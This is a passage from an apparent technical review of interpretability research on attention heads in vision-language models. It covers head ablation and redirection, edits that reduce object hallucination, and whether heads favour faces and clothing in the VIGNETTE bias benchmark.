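$$\big[\ell'(\text{puppy}) - \ell'(\text{goat})\big] - \big[\ell^*(\text{puppy}) - \ell^*(\text{goat})\big]$$

This method is less vulnerable to redundancy, because restoring one of two heads that carry the same information can be enough to bring back "puppy", even when disabling one changes nothing. Using a second natural picture also avoids the strange inputs that noise or zeros produce.

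Golovanevsky and colleagues used three sets of questions: one about objects and actions, one about the states of objects, and one about facial expressions. They also changed the answer options in the text to find heads that respond to words. They called a head universal if its effect was more than two standard deviations above the average in every set. If the effects followed a bell curve, about 23 of the model's 1,024 heads would pass in any one set by chance, but if the sets were unrelated, almost certainly none would pass in all three. Heads that do pass in all three are therefore likely to have a real role.

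They list 21 universal heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, about 2% of the total. Twelve stand out when the picture changes, two when the text changes and seven in both cases. All are in layer 14 or later, which supports Kim and colleagues' finding that the heads that distinguish one answer from another are not in the early layers. However, none of the nine heads in Kim and colleagues' top-five lists for a dog and a boat are among the 21. Two photographs are a small sample, and the replacement transfers a head's entire output at the "Assistant:" token, including information from other words.

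Golovanevsky and colleagues then looked at where the universal heads attend. In BLIP, which has separate cross-attention layers, one head attended to the object named in the text, and to the mouth when the question was about an emotion. In LLaVA, all seven heads that respond to both pictures and text gave less attention than other heads to a few uninformative patches, and spread their attention more evenly over the rest of the image. The uninformative patches receive extremely high attention on average and resemble visual sink tokens.

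From this, Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that attention heads in LLaVA do not connect words with particular parts of the image. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because they examined the attention maps of only those seven heads. The twelve heads that respond only to changes in the picture are better candidates for this role. The localization heads in the same model, which outline objects accurately, show that some heads do connect phrases with places in the image.

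### Disabling a few heads in newer models

Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads*, report the largest effects from disabling a few heads. They looked for "context-aware retrieval" (CoRe) heads in Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3.5. A head scores highly if the question's tokens give much of their attention to the part of the input that contains the answer. Attention to other parts of the image doesn't count, so this ranking differs from one based on the share of attention that goes to the whole image.

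They disabled the top 5, 10, 20 or 30 heads while the models answered questions about long documents made up of page images. They repeated this with the lowest-ranked heads and with random ones. The table shows the accuracy they report for the top heads:

| Top heads disabled | Qwen3-VL-4B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| 30 | Below 7% | Below 7% |

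Disabling the lowest-ranked heads had little effect, even less than disabling random heads. Qwen3-VL-4B lost 40% of its accuracy when just five heads were disabled. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, thirty heads are 3.8% of the 784 total. That model did poorly on these documents even before any heads were disabled, so its results are less informative.

The way Sun and colleagues disable a head complicates the comparison. Their published algorithm sets all the head's attention scores to zero just before the softmax. Equal scores give equal weights, so the head stays active and attends evenly to the whole input, both text and images. As printed, the algorithm does this after the step that stops tokens from attending to later positions, so zeroing the scores would undo that restriction for the disabled heads.

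Making a head attend evenly changes it more if it normally focuses on one page than if its attention is already spread out. Sun and colleagues describe CoRe heads as focused and the lowest-ranked heads as diffuse, so the method disturbs the top heads more. This may explain some of the gap between top and bottom heads. Replacing the information each head takes from the image with averages would be a cleaner test.

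A second experiment supports their conclusion. This time, Sun and colleagues left the top heads intact and restricted all the others, which could attend only to the first few tokens and a short stretch of nearby ones while the model processed its input. With 2.6% of heads unrestricted, LLaVA-OneVision scored 61.0% on a set of questions about long videos, compared with 64.7% normally. With 19.1% unrestricted, it scored 64.8%. A small group of unrestricted heads is therefore nearly enough for these questions. Sun and colleagues didn't test random groups of unrestricted heads, so it is unclear how much the scores depend on which heads are left unrestricted.

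CoRe heads also seem less replaceable than the heads that name objects in LLaVA-1.5, perhaps because of the task. The main object in a photograph covers many patches, so many heads can pick up enough information to name it. A fact on one page of a long document is much easier to miss, so fewer heads may be able to find it and take over when others fail. Sun and colleagues found that head rankings in Qwen3-VL-4B were similar across photographs, videos and two kinds of document (rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.92), and about 30 heads were in the top 5% for all four. But they tested the effect of disabling those heads only on long documents. The input for a decision about two people in one picture, as in *VIGNETTE*, is closer in length to the input for the object-naming task, where the model had more redundancy.

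## Redirecting heads to another part of the image

Ablation shows what a model loses when a head stops working, but not whether the head determines which part of the picture the answer describes. To test that, researchers can leave the head running, force its attention onto a chosen region, and see whether the answer changes to match. Gandikota and Bau found that this worked very well in Qwen3-VL-8B but much less well in LLaVA models.

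### Finding heads that follow the question

Each question was about one panel of a six-panel comic strip. Gandikota and Bau chose the heads by gaze score, the average attention that a head gives to that panel. They averaged the scores over 500 strips.

A head that always gives 0.60 of its attention to the correct panel scores 0.60. A head that gives 0.60 to the first panel regardless of the question scores 0.10, because the first panel is correct one time in six. A head that always gives 0.02 to the correct panel and nothing to the rest of the image follows the question perfectly but scores 0.02, because Gandikota and Bau did not rescale the weights. They wanted heads that both follow the question and take in a substantial amount from the image.

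Most heads in Qwen3-VL-8B score 0.05 or less, while a few score above 0.5. When the model described a whole strip without being asked about any particular panel, the attention of the top 100 heads moved from panel to panel along with the text.

### Forcing the heads onto one panel

The movement could be a by-product of the description, so Gandikota and Bau changed it directly. Before the softmax, they added a constant δ to a head's scores for the image tokens of one chosen panel and subtracted δ from its scores for the other five:

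$$s_t \leftarrow \begin{cases} s_t + \delta & \text{if } t \text{ is in the chosen panel} \\ s_t - \delta & \text{if } t \text{ is in another panel} \end{cases}$$

They set δ to 10,000, which is effectively infinite. They describe attention to text as untouched, which is true of the scores but not of the resulting weights, since a head's weights must add up to 1. Suppose a head gives 0.70 of its attention to text and 0.05 to each panel. With δ = 1, the chosen panel's share rises to about 0.15. With δ = 10, it rises above 0.999, leaving almost nothing for the text. The edit therefore redirects the head within the image and also makes it attend to the image far more than it normally would.

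The test used 500 new strips, each with six clearly different scenes. The question was about the whole strip ("What is the main action or event happening in this comic strip?"). Each panel was the target once, which gave 3,000 trials. A language model, Claude Sonnet, then matched each answer to the panel it fitted best. Choosing at random would be correct 16.7% of the time.

Redirecting the top 100 heads moved the answer to the chosen panel in 83.1% of trials. Redirecting just five heads did so in 36.0%. The table compares gaze heads with two older kinds, image heads and localization heads. Image heads have unusually high attention to the image for their layer.

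| Heads redirected | Gaze heads | Image heads | Localization heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 10.0% | 24.3% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 63.2% | 36.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 69.0% | 60.2% | 14.6% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 58.2% | 58.8% | 13.5% |

The ten heads with the highest image attention for their layer gave no more control than ten random heads. This is further evidence against ranking heads by image attention, as *VIGNETTE* did. With 100 heads the difference is much smaller, partly because the lists then share more heads.

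When Gandikota and Bau edited all 1,152 heads, the output became incoherent and the score fell to 0.9%. We would expect this if the edit cuts heads off from the text, because no head could then carry information between words. The same effect may explain why accuracy declined when they edited more than 100 heads.

The random heads failed partly because they came from layers 20 to 35. When the researchers instead drew 100 heads from any layer, choosing among those with below-median gaze scores, the answer moved to the chosen panel in 38.6% of trials. That is less than half the figure for gaze heads, but it shows that forcing many heads onto one region can influence the answer even when those heads don't normally follow the question.

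Other checks support the main result. A much milder edit, with δ = 10, still reached 79.8% accuracy. Rewording the question lowered accuracy to between 60% and 80%. Gandikota and Bau also changed the target every 50 tokens while the model described a strip. The model kept numbering its descriptions 1, 2, 3, but their content followed the new targets. A judge without access to the schedule matched 71.1% of the segments to the intended panel, compared with 16.4% when the researchers redirected random heads.

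#### Photographs

Comic panels have clear borders, so Gandikota and Bau also tried photographs from COCO. They redirected the same 100 heads to the box around one labelled object and asked, "What is the main object in this part of the image?" Over 23,452 objects, the answer named the target 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they redirected random heads. Accuracy was 80.3% for large objects and 61.7% for small ones, but they had excluded most small objects because the boxes covered too few image tokens.

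This comparison is slightly less reliable than the comic test because the judge was told which object was the target and might have accepted vague answers. But the same judge scored the random heads, so leniency is unlikely to explain the 50-point gap. The heads found with comics therefore also affect which part of an ordinary photograph Qwen3-VL-8B describes.

### The weaker result in LLaVA

Gandikota and Bau repeated the search for gaze heads in each of the other models and varied the number of heads they redirected. The table shows the best result for each model.

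| Model | Heads redirected | Gaze heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 150 | 38.7% | 16.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Some of the control figures are below chance because the scoring counts an answer that barely changes as a miss.

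LLaVA-1.5 has heads that influence which panel it describes, since 39.0% is well above chance and the control. But the researchers had to redirect 10% of the heads in the 13B model and nearly 15% in the 7B model, and the answer still missed the chosen panel most of the time.

The result is weaker still for LLaVA-1.6-7B, the model in the *VIGNETTE* case study. The gap between gaze heads and other heads is 8.6 percentage points, and it may be less certain than it looks. Gandikota and Bau state that they used 3,000 trials, but in their full results for the five models outside the Qwen3-VL family that they swept most closely, every percentage is a multiple of one third of a point, as it would be with 300 trials. With 300 trials, the gap would be only about 2.3 standard errors. The gap was wider with 25 heads (25.0% against 9.7%), so the ranking does carry some information in LLaVA-1.6. With 200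 or more heads, the gaze heads did worse than the others.

These results do not support the idea that a small group of heads controls what LLaVA-1.6 describes, but they don't rule it out, because the method may have missed those heads. The gaze score depends on questions about "the fourth panel from the left", and if a model cannot count the panels, its heads have no clear location to follow. Gandikota and Bau do not report how often the LLaVA models describe the correct panel when asked about it directly. LLaVA-1.5-7B has localization heads that follow phrases accurately, but the researchers redirected localization heads only in Qwen3-VL-8B.

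### Is a frozen image encoder the reason?

Gandikota and Bau hypothesize that gaze heads may form only if developers train the image encoder together with the language model. They classify Qwen2-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ovis1.5 as models with trained encoders, and both LLaVA versions and Bunny as models with frozen ones. They argue that an encoder trained only to match whole pictures with captions might not describe each patch distinctly enough for a small set of heads to select the right patches.

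The classification is wrong for LLaVA-1.6. LLaVA's developers state in the release's model card that they trained only the projector in the first stage and the "full model" in the second. Bi and colleagues also list LLaVA-1.6 as fully trainable. A follow-up by the same developers, LLaVA (2024), describes a very similar model with the same encoder and Vicuna-7B. Its learning rate was 0.000002 for the encoder and 0.00002 for the language model, so the encoder changed more slowly but was not frozen.

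This correction removes much of the support for the hypothesis. LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B started from the same encoder and language model, but only LLaVA-1.6's training updated the encoder. If training the encoder were enough, LLaVA-1.6 should have done better, but its peak was slightly lower (35.3% against 38.7%). A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true, because gaze heads may need more encoder training than LLaVA-1.6 received. LLaVA-1.6's developers trained the encoder on only 760,000 examples, while Ovis's developers trained theirs in two of three stages and Qwen2-VL's trained theirs from end to end.

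The other main comparison is between Bunny and Ovis1.5. Both use the SigLIP encoder, which is frozen in Bunny and trained in Ovis1.5. Bunny's best result was 8.3%, compared with 68.7% for Ovis1.5. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because InternVL3.5-2B reached 64.0%. But Bunny also has a different language model, and the edit often made it refuse to answer, so its low score may partly reflect how easily the edit disrupts it. To settle whether freezing the encoder matters, researchers would need to train two copies of one model that differ only in that respect.

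### Did LLaVA see the panels clearly?

Image resolution is another possible explanation. The comic strips were 1,536 pixels wide and 256 high, while LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. Its standard software enlarges each strip until the short side fits, then keeps only the middle, which leaves about one of the six panels. Gandikota and Bau noticed this cropping and squashed each strip into a square instead. In LLaVA-1.5, squashing the strips raised the result for 100 heads from 17.8% to 24.7%.

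Squashing keeps all six panels but reduces each panel's width to a sixth of what it was relative to its height. In LLaVA-1.5, each panel becomes 56 pixels wide and 336 high, covering 4 columns of 24 image tokens, or 96 tokens. Padding the strip to a square would have kept the panels' proportions but left only 16 tokens per panel. The table compares LLaVA-1.5 with three models that did better, using sizes calculated from the image formats.

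| Model | Panel size in pixels | Image tokens per panel | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 256 × 256 | 64 | 83.1% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 64 × 384 | About 121 | 68.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75 × 448 | About 43 | 62.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56 × 336 | 96 | 39.0% |

A shortage of image tokens can't be the reason, because LLaVA-1.5 had more per panel than Qwen3-VL or InternVL3.5. Distortion alone doesn't explain it either, since Ovis and InternVL3.5 received equally distorted panels. But distortion and LLaVA-1.5's frozen encoder could together be the reason. That encoder learned from ordinary pictures and may cope worse with squashed ones than an encoder trained further on charts, documents and other varied images.

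Squashing the strip put LLaVA-1.6 at a particular disadvantage. Its widest tile arrangement, 1,344 pixels across, would have left each panel undistorted at 224 pixels wide. Because the researchers first shrank the strip to 336 by 336 pixels, the extra tiles could not restore the lost detail. A two-panel strip or the COCO test would test both LLaVA models more fairly, but Gandikota and Bau ran the COCO test only on Qwen3-VL-8B.

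### Letting only 32 heads read the image

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) later identified a smaller group of gaze heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and explained how these heads receive the signal that directs their attention, in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They showed the model rows of four panels, each containing a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model had to produce the letter at the colon.

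They found that the model works out the location before it retrieves the letter. At the word "star", 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 match the word to a panel. Another 16 heads carry that panel's location to the colon, where the gaze heads use it to retrieve the letter.

To find the gaze heads, the researchers ran the model on two images with different questions and copied one head's query from the first run into the second. If the head uses the location, the model should answer with the second image's letter at the first run's location. Copying the queries of the best 32 heads had this effect in 74.0% of cases, compared with 0.0% for random heads. This intervention is gentler than forcing attention onto a panel, because the model produced the copied queries itself and the heads could still attend to text.

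Gandikota and colleagues then let all heads attend to the image at the shape word, but only the 32 gaze heads at the colon, and blocked attention to the image everywhere else. The model still gave the right letter in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when 32 random heads replaced the gaze heads. So the gaze heads, which make up 2.8% of the model's heads, can supply the letter almost by themselves once other heads have located the panel.

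In the reverse test, the researchers blocked only the 32 gaze heads from the image, and 88.2% of the answers were still right. The tokens between the shape word and the colon had also picked up the letter from the image. When the researchers blocked this route too, only 2.6% of the answers were still right. As with object naming in LLaVA-1.5, a small group of heads is enough but not essential. However, models differ in how well they answer without their gaze heads. In Qwen3-VL-2B, blocking 16 of them left only 25.5% of the answers right.

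Which heads are involved also depends on what the model has to retrieve. Of the 32 heads, 23 are among the 100 found with comics. For drawn objects instead of letters, copying the outputs of the same 32 heads from a run on another image transferred the object in 9.8% of cases, while copying those of the best 32 heads for that task transferred it in 86.1%. The count of 32 therefore applies to reading letters and plain shapes, and a question about people might involve other heads.

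The study includes one model from the LLaVA family, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, but does not test its individual heads. Copying the entire vector at the colon from one run to another moved the answer to the other run's panel in 84.0% of cases. This newer LLaVA model therefore has usable location information at the point where it answers, as Qwen3-VL-8B does. It is unknown whether a few heads then use that information to fetch the content.

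### Strengthening attention to the image

Other researchers have edited attention to stop models from describing objects that aren't in the picture. Their results show whether making heads attend more to the image improves the answers.

Tang and colleagues combined two edits in LLaVA-1.5. The first multiplies attention from text to the more important image tokens by 10 or 20, in all heads from near the start of the network onwards. The second reduces attention to text in chosen heads only, for example by 60% for the system text in heads that attend mostly to it. Rescaling the remaining attention then raises the image's share. A head that gives 0.85 of its attention to the system text and 0.10 to the image would then give about 0.20 to the image.

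They tested captions of COCO photographs, limited to 64 tokens:

| Edit | Captions with an invented object | Share of object mentions that are invented | Objects in the image that the caption mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 6.8% | 59.1% |
| Image tokens, all heads | 16.0% | 5.3% | 58.4% |
| Text attention, chosen heads | 16.0% | 4.8% | 56.7% |
| Both | 15.0% | 3.8% | 63.1% |

Each edit helps a little, and the edit to chosen heads works about as well as the edit to all heads. Combining them also increases the number of real objects the captions mention, so the improvement doesn't come from describing less of the image.

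Kang and colleagues' earlier method is a closer test of strengthening image attention in selected heads, because it takes heads that already attend to useful parts of the image and moves their attention from sinks to the other image tokens. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, it had almost no effect on LLaVA-1.5, whose F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on the hardest version of POPE rose from 73.5 to 73.6. A method that strengthens attention to all image tokens equally reached 77.8, and Tang and colleagues' own method reached 84.4. The figures come from a group with a competing method, but they give no evidence that a few heads are the best place to add image attention.

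Disabling visual heads has a larger effect. When Tang and colleagues masked the four heads with the most image attention, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 20.0% to 46.0%, while masking random heads left it unchanged. They do not make clear whether they masked four heads in the whole model or four in each layer, which would be 128 in total. Either way, LLaVA-1.5's captions depend on some of the heads that attend most to the image, even though increasing image attention in selected heads may have little effect.

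#### Retraining 32 heads

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, used a different method to choose 32 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They first looked for heads whose attention to the image drops when the model names an invented object. They then ablated these candidates one at a time and kept the 32 with the largest effect on the probability of those names. The 32 heads are spread over 19 layers.

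The researchers retrained only these heads, using pairs of captions in which a human caption was preferred to one of the model's own captions with an invented object. They also added a penalty during writing. If *g* is the average image attention share of the 32 heads, the logit of every object word *v* changes as follows:

$$\ell_v \leftarrow \ell_v + 10 \, \min(0,\; g - 0.08)$$

The penalty is zero while *g* is at least 0.08. If the heads stop attending to the image completely, each object word's logit falls by 0.8, which cuts its odds against other words by a little more than half. The penalty uses low image attention as a warning that the next object may be invented, but does not increase that attention.

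On 400 photographs, the two changes together reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 37.0% to 23.0%. But the average caption also shrank from 61 words to 30, which left fewer chances for a mistake, and the share of real objects mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. The penalty alone barely changed caption length and reduced the share of captions with an invented object only to 31.0%.

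A separate test on 200 photographs suggests that the choice of heads matters. Retraining 32 random heads from the same layers gave 40.0%, about the same as the original model, while retraining the chosen heads gave 10.0%. The 10.0% is hard to reconcile with the main test, where the retrained heads without the penalty gave 26.5%, and Sandhu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The comparison shows that retraining the chosen heads is an effective way to change LLaVA-1.5-7B's behaviour. But the retrained model also wrote much shorter captions, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from better use of the image.

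## Whether the dominant heads favour faces and clothing

Raj and colleagues reported that the most active heads in LLaVA-1.6-7B usually aligned with faces and clothing, but they judged this by eye. Adding up each head's attention inside outlined regions would not be enough to test this, because even a head with no preference would put more total attention on a large region than on a small one.

### Adjusting for the size of a region

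The adjustment divides a region's share of the head's image attention by its share of the image tokens. For a region *r* in an image with tokens *I*,

$$R_r = \frac{\sum_{j \in r} a_j \,/\, \sum_{j \in I} a_j}{|r| \,/\, |I|}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the region receives exactly what its size predicts. If a face fills 5% of the patches and receives 15% of a head's image attention, the ratio is 3, so the head attends to the face three times as much as an even spread would. Here is a full set of invented figures for one head:

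| Region | Share of patches | Share of image attention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 5% | 15% | 3.0 |
| Clothing | 30% | 36% | 1.2 |
| Tools | 15% | 24% | 1.6 |
| Background | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |

Relative to its size, the clothing receives less attention than the tools and far less than the face. It might still look like the head's main target on a heat map, because it receives the most attention in total.

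The outlines have to be matched to image tokens. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026), a study of object hallucination, does this for LLaVA-1.5 by labelling the pixels with a segmentation model and giving each image token the label that covers the largest part of its patch. The choice of rule matters most for small regions. A face 42 pixels wide spans only three patches, so treating the patches on its edge differently could change its ratio considerably. In LLaVA-1.6, the face appears in both the tiles and the overview, and the count has to include both.

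Visual sink tokens can also distort the result. Suppose the head in the table also had a sink in the background that took 40% of its image attention, and the other tokens shared the remainder in the same proportions as before. The face's share would fall from 15% to 9% and its ratio from 3.0 to 1.8, although the head's preference among the other tokens would be the same. Researchers should therefore leave sinks out of the calculation.

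The ratio's maximum depends on the region's size. It is 20 for a region that fills 5% of the picture but 3.3 for one that fills 30%, which makes faces and clothing hard to compare when attention is very concentrated. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure without this problem, the probability that a random patch inside the region receives more attention than a random patch outside it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no preference, whatever the region's size. This measure doesn't show how much more attention the patch receives, so it works best alongside the ratio.

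### What researchers have measured

No published study seems to have calculated such a ratio for individual heads in a LLaVA-style model for questions about emotion, occupation or gender. The closest work is on Llama 3.2 Vision, which receives image information through separate cross-attention layers.

In *Anatomy of a Feeling*, Saim, Duong and colleagues (2025) asked the 11-billion-parameter version, "What is the emotion displayed in the image?" They averaged attention over all the heads and text tokens in each cross-attention layer and overlaid the result on the photograph. The model attended strongly to faces, especially mouths, in layers 13 to 28. With layers numbered from zero, that range contains four of the model's eight cross-attention layers.

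They then covered the faces with a block of solid colour. In some pictures, attention stayed on the block and the area around it. In others it moved away, but attention to the rest of the body did not increase. The model also became worse at naming the emotion. On HECO, a collection of photographs of people in everyday settings, its F1 score fell from 26.2% to 14.4%.

A longer prompt, with an explanation of how bodies express emotion and an instruction to describe the relevant body parts, raised the score on covered faces to 22.5%. The model could therefore make some use of posture and gesture when prompted to, so its reliance on faces may not be completely fixed.

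The study is weak evidence for a general preference for faces. Saim and colleagues show heat maps but no numbers adjusted for area, and for a question about emotion the face is usually the best evidence in the picture. Attention stayed on faces even when they were covered, which is more interesting because the expression was no longer visible. But a block of solid colour is unusual in a photograph and might draw attention wherever it appeared. Covering an equal area elsewhere in the picture would distinguish between the two explanations.

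Saim and colleagues averaged over heads, so their result also can't show whether a few heads were responsible. The caption of the chef example in *VIGNETTE* names Llama 3.2, so the result fits that example better than it fits the case study of LLaVA-1.6.

There is evidence that faces affect LLaVA models' answers, but not that particular heads attend to faces. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 on 400 images of things that look like faces but aren't. The model answered "Human" for 59% of the face-like regions, about a quarter of the same regions after scrambling, and about an eighth of background regions. It answered "Human" for every real face and never for a patch of plain average colour. The arrangement of facial features therefore affects LLaVA-1.5's answers. The effect isn't equally strong in all models. Qwen2-VL answered "Human" for 51% of both face-like and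 background regions.

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested vision-language models on more than 800 pictures of workers whose gender was hard to tell. Changing the colour of the clothes shifted the gender associations in the models' internal representations. Information about clothing must therefore reach those representations, but it could do so through many heads that have no special preference for clothing.

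Human attention is a risky guide to where a model looks. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compared the regions that LLaVA-1.5 focuses on with maps of human attention for the same questions. The overlap was 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rank correlation was −0.20. The results for LLaVA-OneVision were almost the same. These figures cover many kinds of question, so they don't rule out closer agreement on faces.

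### Why the VIGNETTE images favour faces and clothing

Even with careful measurements, the images and questions in *VIGNETTE* would make a preference for faces and clothing hard to interpret. The pictures show people at half or full length with their faces visible, and Raj and colleagues do not report how much of the frame the people fill. If clothing covered 25% of a picture and faces 3%, a head that spread its image attention evenly would still put 28% of it on them.

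Clothing also often shows who is who. The two annotators who checked 1,200 of the single-person images also marked which visual cues had helped them recognise the intended identity. The table shows how many images each annotator marked for each cue and how often the two agreed on whether it applied. The last column shows the agreement expected if each had marked the same number of images as they actually did, but at random.

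| Cue | Annotator A | Annotator B | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 889 | 905 | 60.0% | 62.2% |
| Clothing | 835 | 872 | 58.2% | 58.9% |
| Skin tone | 742 | 768 | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| Background | 500 | 532 | 52.3% | 50.9% |
| Facial features | 417 | 439 | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| Hairstyle | 315 | 341 | 61.0% | 60.2% |

Both annotators marked clothing for about 70% of the images and objects for about 75%. They marked facial features only about half as often as clothing. Telling a police officer from a plumber requires attention to the uniform, so a model that attends to clothing can be attending to the evidence it needs to answer the question.

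The annotators reached similar totals, but they agreed about individual images no more often than chance would predict. The table therefore supports the general point that clothes and objects often help to identify people in these pictures, but it can't show which cue mattered in each one.

The answer options give the model another reason to look at people. In most of the benchmark, the options are the two identities, such as "bald man" and "tattooed man". To choose between them, the model has to match each label to a person by examining people's heads and skin. If the case study used the same kind of options, its attention heads may have been matching labels to people rather than judging who would make the better cook.

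Raj and colleagues ran a version of the decision-making test with "the left person" and "the right person" as the options. Many identities were chosen about as often as before, but several were chosen much more or much less often. It would be useful to compare attention maps from the two versions. If attention to faces and clothes fell when the options no longer described anyone's appearance, the original labels would explain part of that attention.

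In the decision-making images, both people are doing the same thing. Two cooks at two stoves differ mainly in how they look, so the activity gives the model little basis for preferring either, but a model that must pick one has to compare them somehow. Low attention to pans and kitchens in these images therefore doesn't show that the model would neglect them if one person were cooking well and the other had burnt the food.

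### Heads that always find faces and heads that follow the text

A head might attend to faces in the *VIGNETTE* images because it attends to faces in every picture, or because it attends to whatever the text refers to. "Who should I hire as a cook?" refers to a person, so a head that follows the text would also attend to the people in the image.

Changing the question while keeping the picture would show whether a head is fixed on faces or depends on the text. Suppose a head has a face ratio of 3 for a question about a cook's expression. If the ratio is still 3 when the question is about the pan, the head is fixed on faces. If it falls to 0.6 while the ratio for the pan rises, the head's attention depends on the text. Only the first result would support the idea that the model attends to faces regardless of the question.

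RefCOCO provides indirect evidence, because it divides its test pictures into a set about people and a set about other objects. Kang and colleagues report how often the boxes from their three localization heads were correct on each set. They report the same measure for Shikra and Ferret, which were trained to locate objects. RefCOCO+ is a version of the dataset whose descriptions can't use location words such as "left".

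| Model | RefCOCO, people | RefCOCO, objects | RefCOCO+, people | RefCOCO+, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three heads | 89.8% | 80.2% | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, three heads | 90.0% | 83.3% | 88.5% | 74.0% |
| Shikra-7B | 90.6% | 80.2% | 87.4% | 72.1% |
| Ferret-7B | 91.4% | 82.5% | 87.4% | 73.1% |

The three heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B do better on people than on objects by 9.6 percentage points. The gap is similar for Shikra (10.4 points) and Ferret (8.9), and it widens to between 14 and 16 points for all three 7B models on RefCOCO+. The simplest explanation is that the people in these pictures are easier to find from their descriptions than the objects are, not that the heads favour people.

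The 80.2% score on objects is more informative than the gap, because heads fixed on faces could not box that many objects correctly. These three heads must therefore follow the text. They also cover more than the face when the target is a person, since a correct box has to overlap well with the outline of the whole person and a box around the face alone would be much too small.

This doesn't settle the question for the heads in *VIGNETTE*, which Raj and colleagues chose by average image attention. Heads chosen that way in LLaVA-1.5-13B were poor at finding the object in question, so their attention did not reliably follow the text. They might attend mainly to faces, to attention sinks or to nothing in particular. There could also be a specialised group for faces, like the groups Basile and colleagues found for digits and satellite images, and tests on mixed objects would not necessarily reveal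 it.

### Whether the preference starts in the image encoder

A preference for people could also arise in the image encoder, which might make the vectors for faces more distinctive than those for walls and so easier for heads in the language model to attend to. If a head's face ratio stays constant across questions about a picture, either network could be responsible, but if the ratio changes, the change must come from the language model, because the encoder produces the same vectors for every question.

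The heads in CLIP's encoder appear to specialise. CLIP summarises a picture in one vector, which is the sum of contributions from its heads and other components. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gandelsman and colleagues used this to match individual heads with short written descriptions of what they represent.

Yeo and colleagues looked for heads that carry misleading information, such as a person's gender when the task is to name their occupation. They used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. They selected pictures that went against the model's usual associations, then compared how much each head contributed when the model was wrong and when it was right. They suspected the heads that contributed more to wrong answers, and replaced those heads' outputs with averages.

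This correction, together with a second step that strengthened the useful heads, improved accuracy for the worst-affected groups by more than 50% compared with other training-free methods, in tests of both gender bias and misleading backgrounds. Correcting only the highest-ranked head still brought a significant improvement. A few encoder heads can therefore strongly influence this kind of bias in CLIP. But these heads may detect gender from hair, clothes or posture as well as from faces. LLaVA also uses CLIP's patch vectors rather than its summary vector, so the same heads may matter less there.

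He et al. studied where encoder heads attend. For each head, they added up the attention each patch receives from the other patches, then calculated how well this total separates objects from background. Because some heads favour objects and others favour background, they score each head by the larger of the probability defined earlier and 1 minus that probability, so that both kinds count as specialised.

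Across 16 encoders and vision-language models, the average score was about 0.63 for designs where every patch can attend to every other in all layers, and 0.585 for those where most layers restrict attention to small windows. CLIP's encoder has the unrestricted design but was not among the 16. Two of the encoders, DINOv2 and DINOv3, were trained without a language model and still scored 0.626 and 0.642, so heads can learn to separate objects from background without text.

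These scores are not far above 0.5, and taking the larger value inflates them. A head with a probability of 0.6 in half the pictures and 0.4 in the other half would score 0.6 despite having no overall preference. He and colleagues report that heads keep the same preference from picture to picture, which makes this less of a concern. Their labels separate objects from background but not faces or clothes from the rest of a person. This is a larger limitation, because a head that favours objects would also favour a dog or a ball.

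In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) seem to offer more direct evidence that the encoder contributes to gender bias in LLaVA. They asked questions such as "Is there a male nurse in the photo?", then asked them again with the gender word swapped, mixing one layer's activity from the first run into the second. They attribute 44% to 48% of the effect to encoder layers in LLaVA-1.6-7B, compared with about 30% in LLaVA-1.5.

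These figures are hard to explain because only the question changed between the two runs. The encoder's activity should have been identical in both, so mixing it should have had no effect. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the percentages can't be used to work out how much the encoder and the language model each contribute.

A better experiment would instead blur only the face in a photograph and record which of the encoder's 576 output patch vectors change. If only the vectors for the face changed, attention to those patches would be a good guide to how a head uses the face. But some background patches carry information about objects elsewhere in the picture, so their vectors might change too. A head could then pick up information about a face while attending to the wall behind it, and its face ratio would understate how much it uses the face.

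## Whether head concentration explains judging people by appearance

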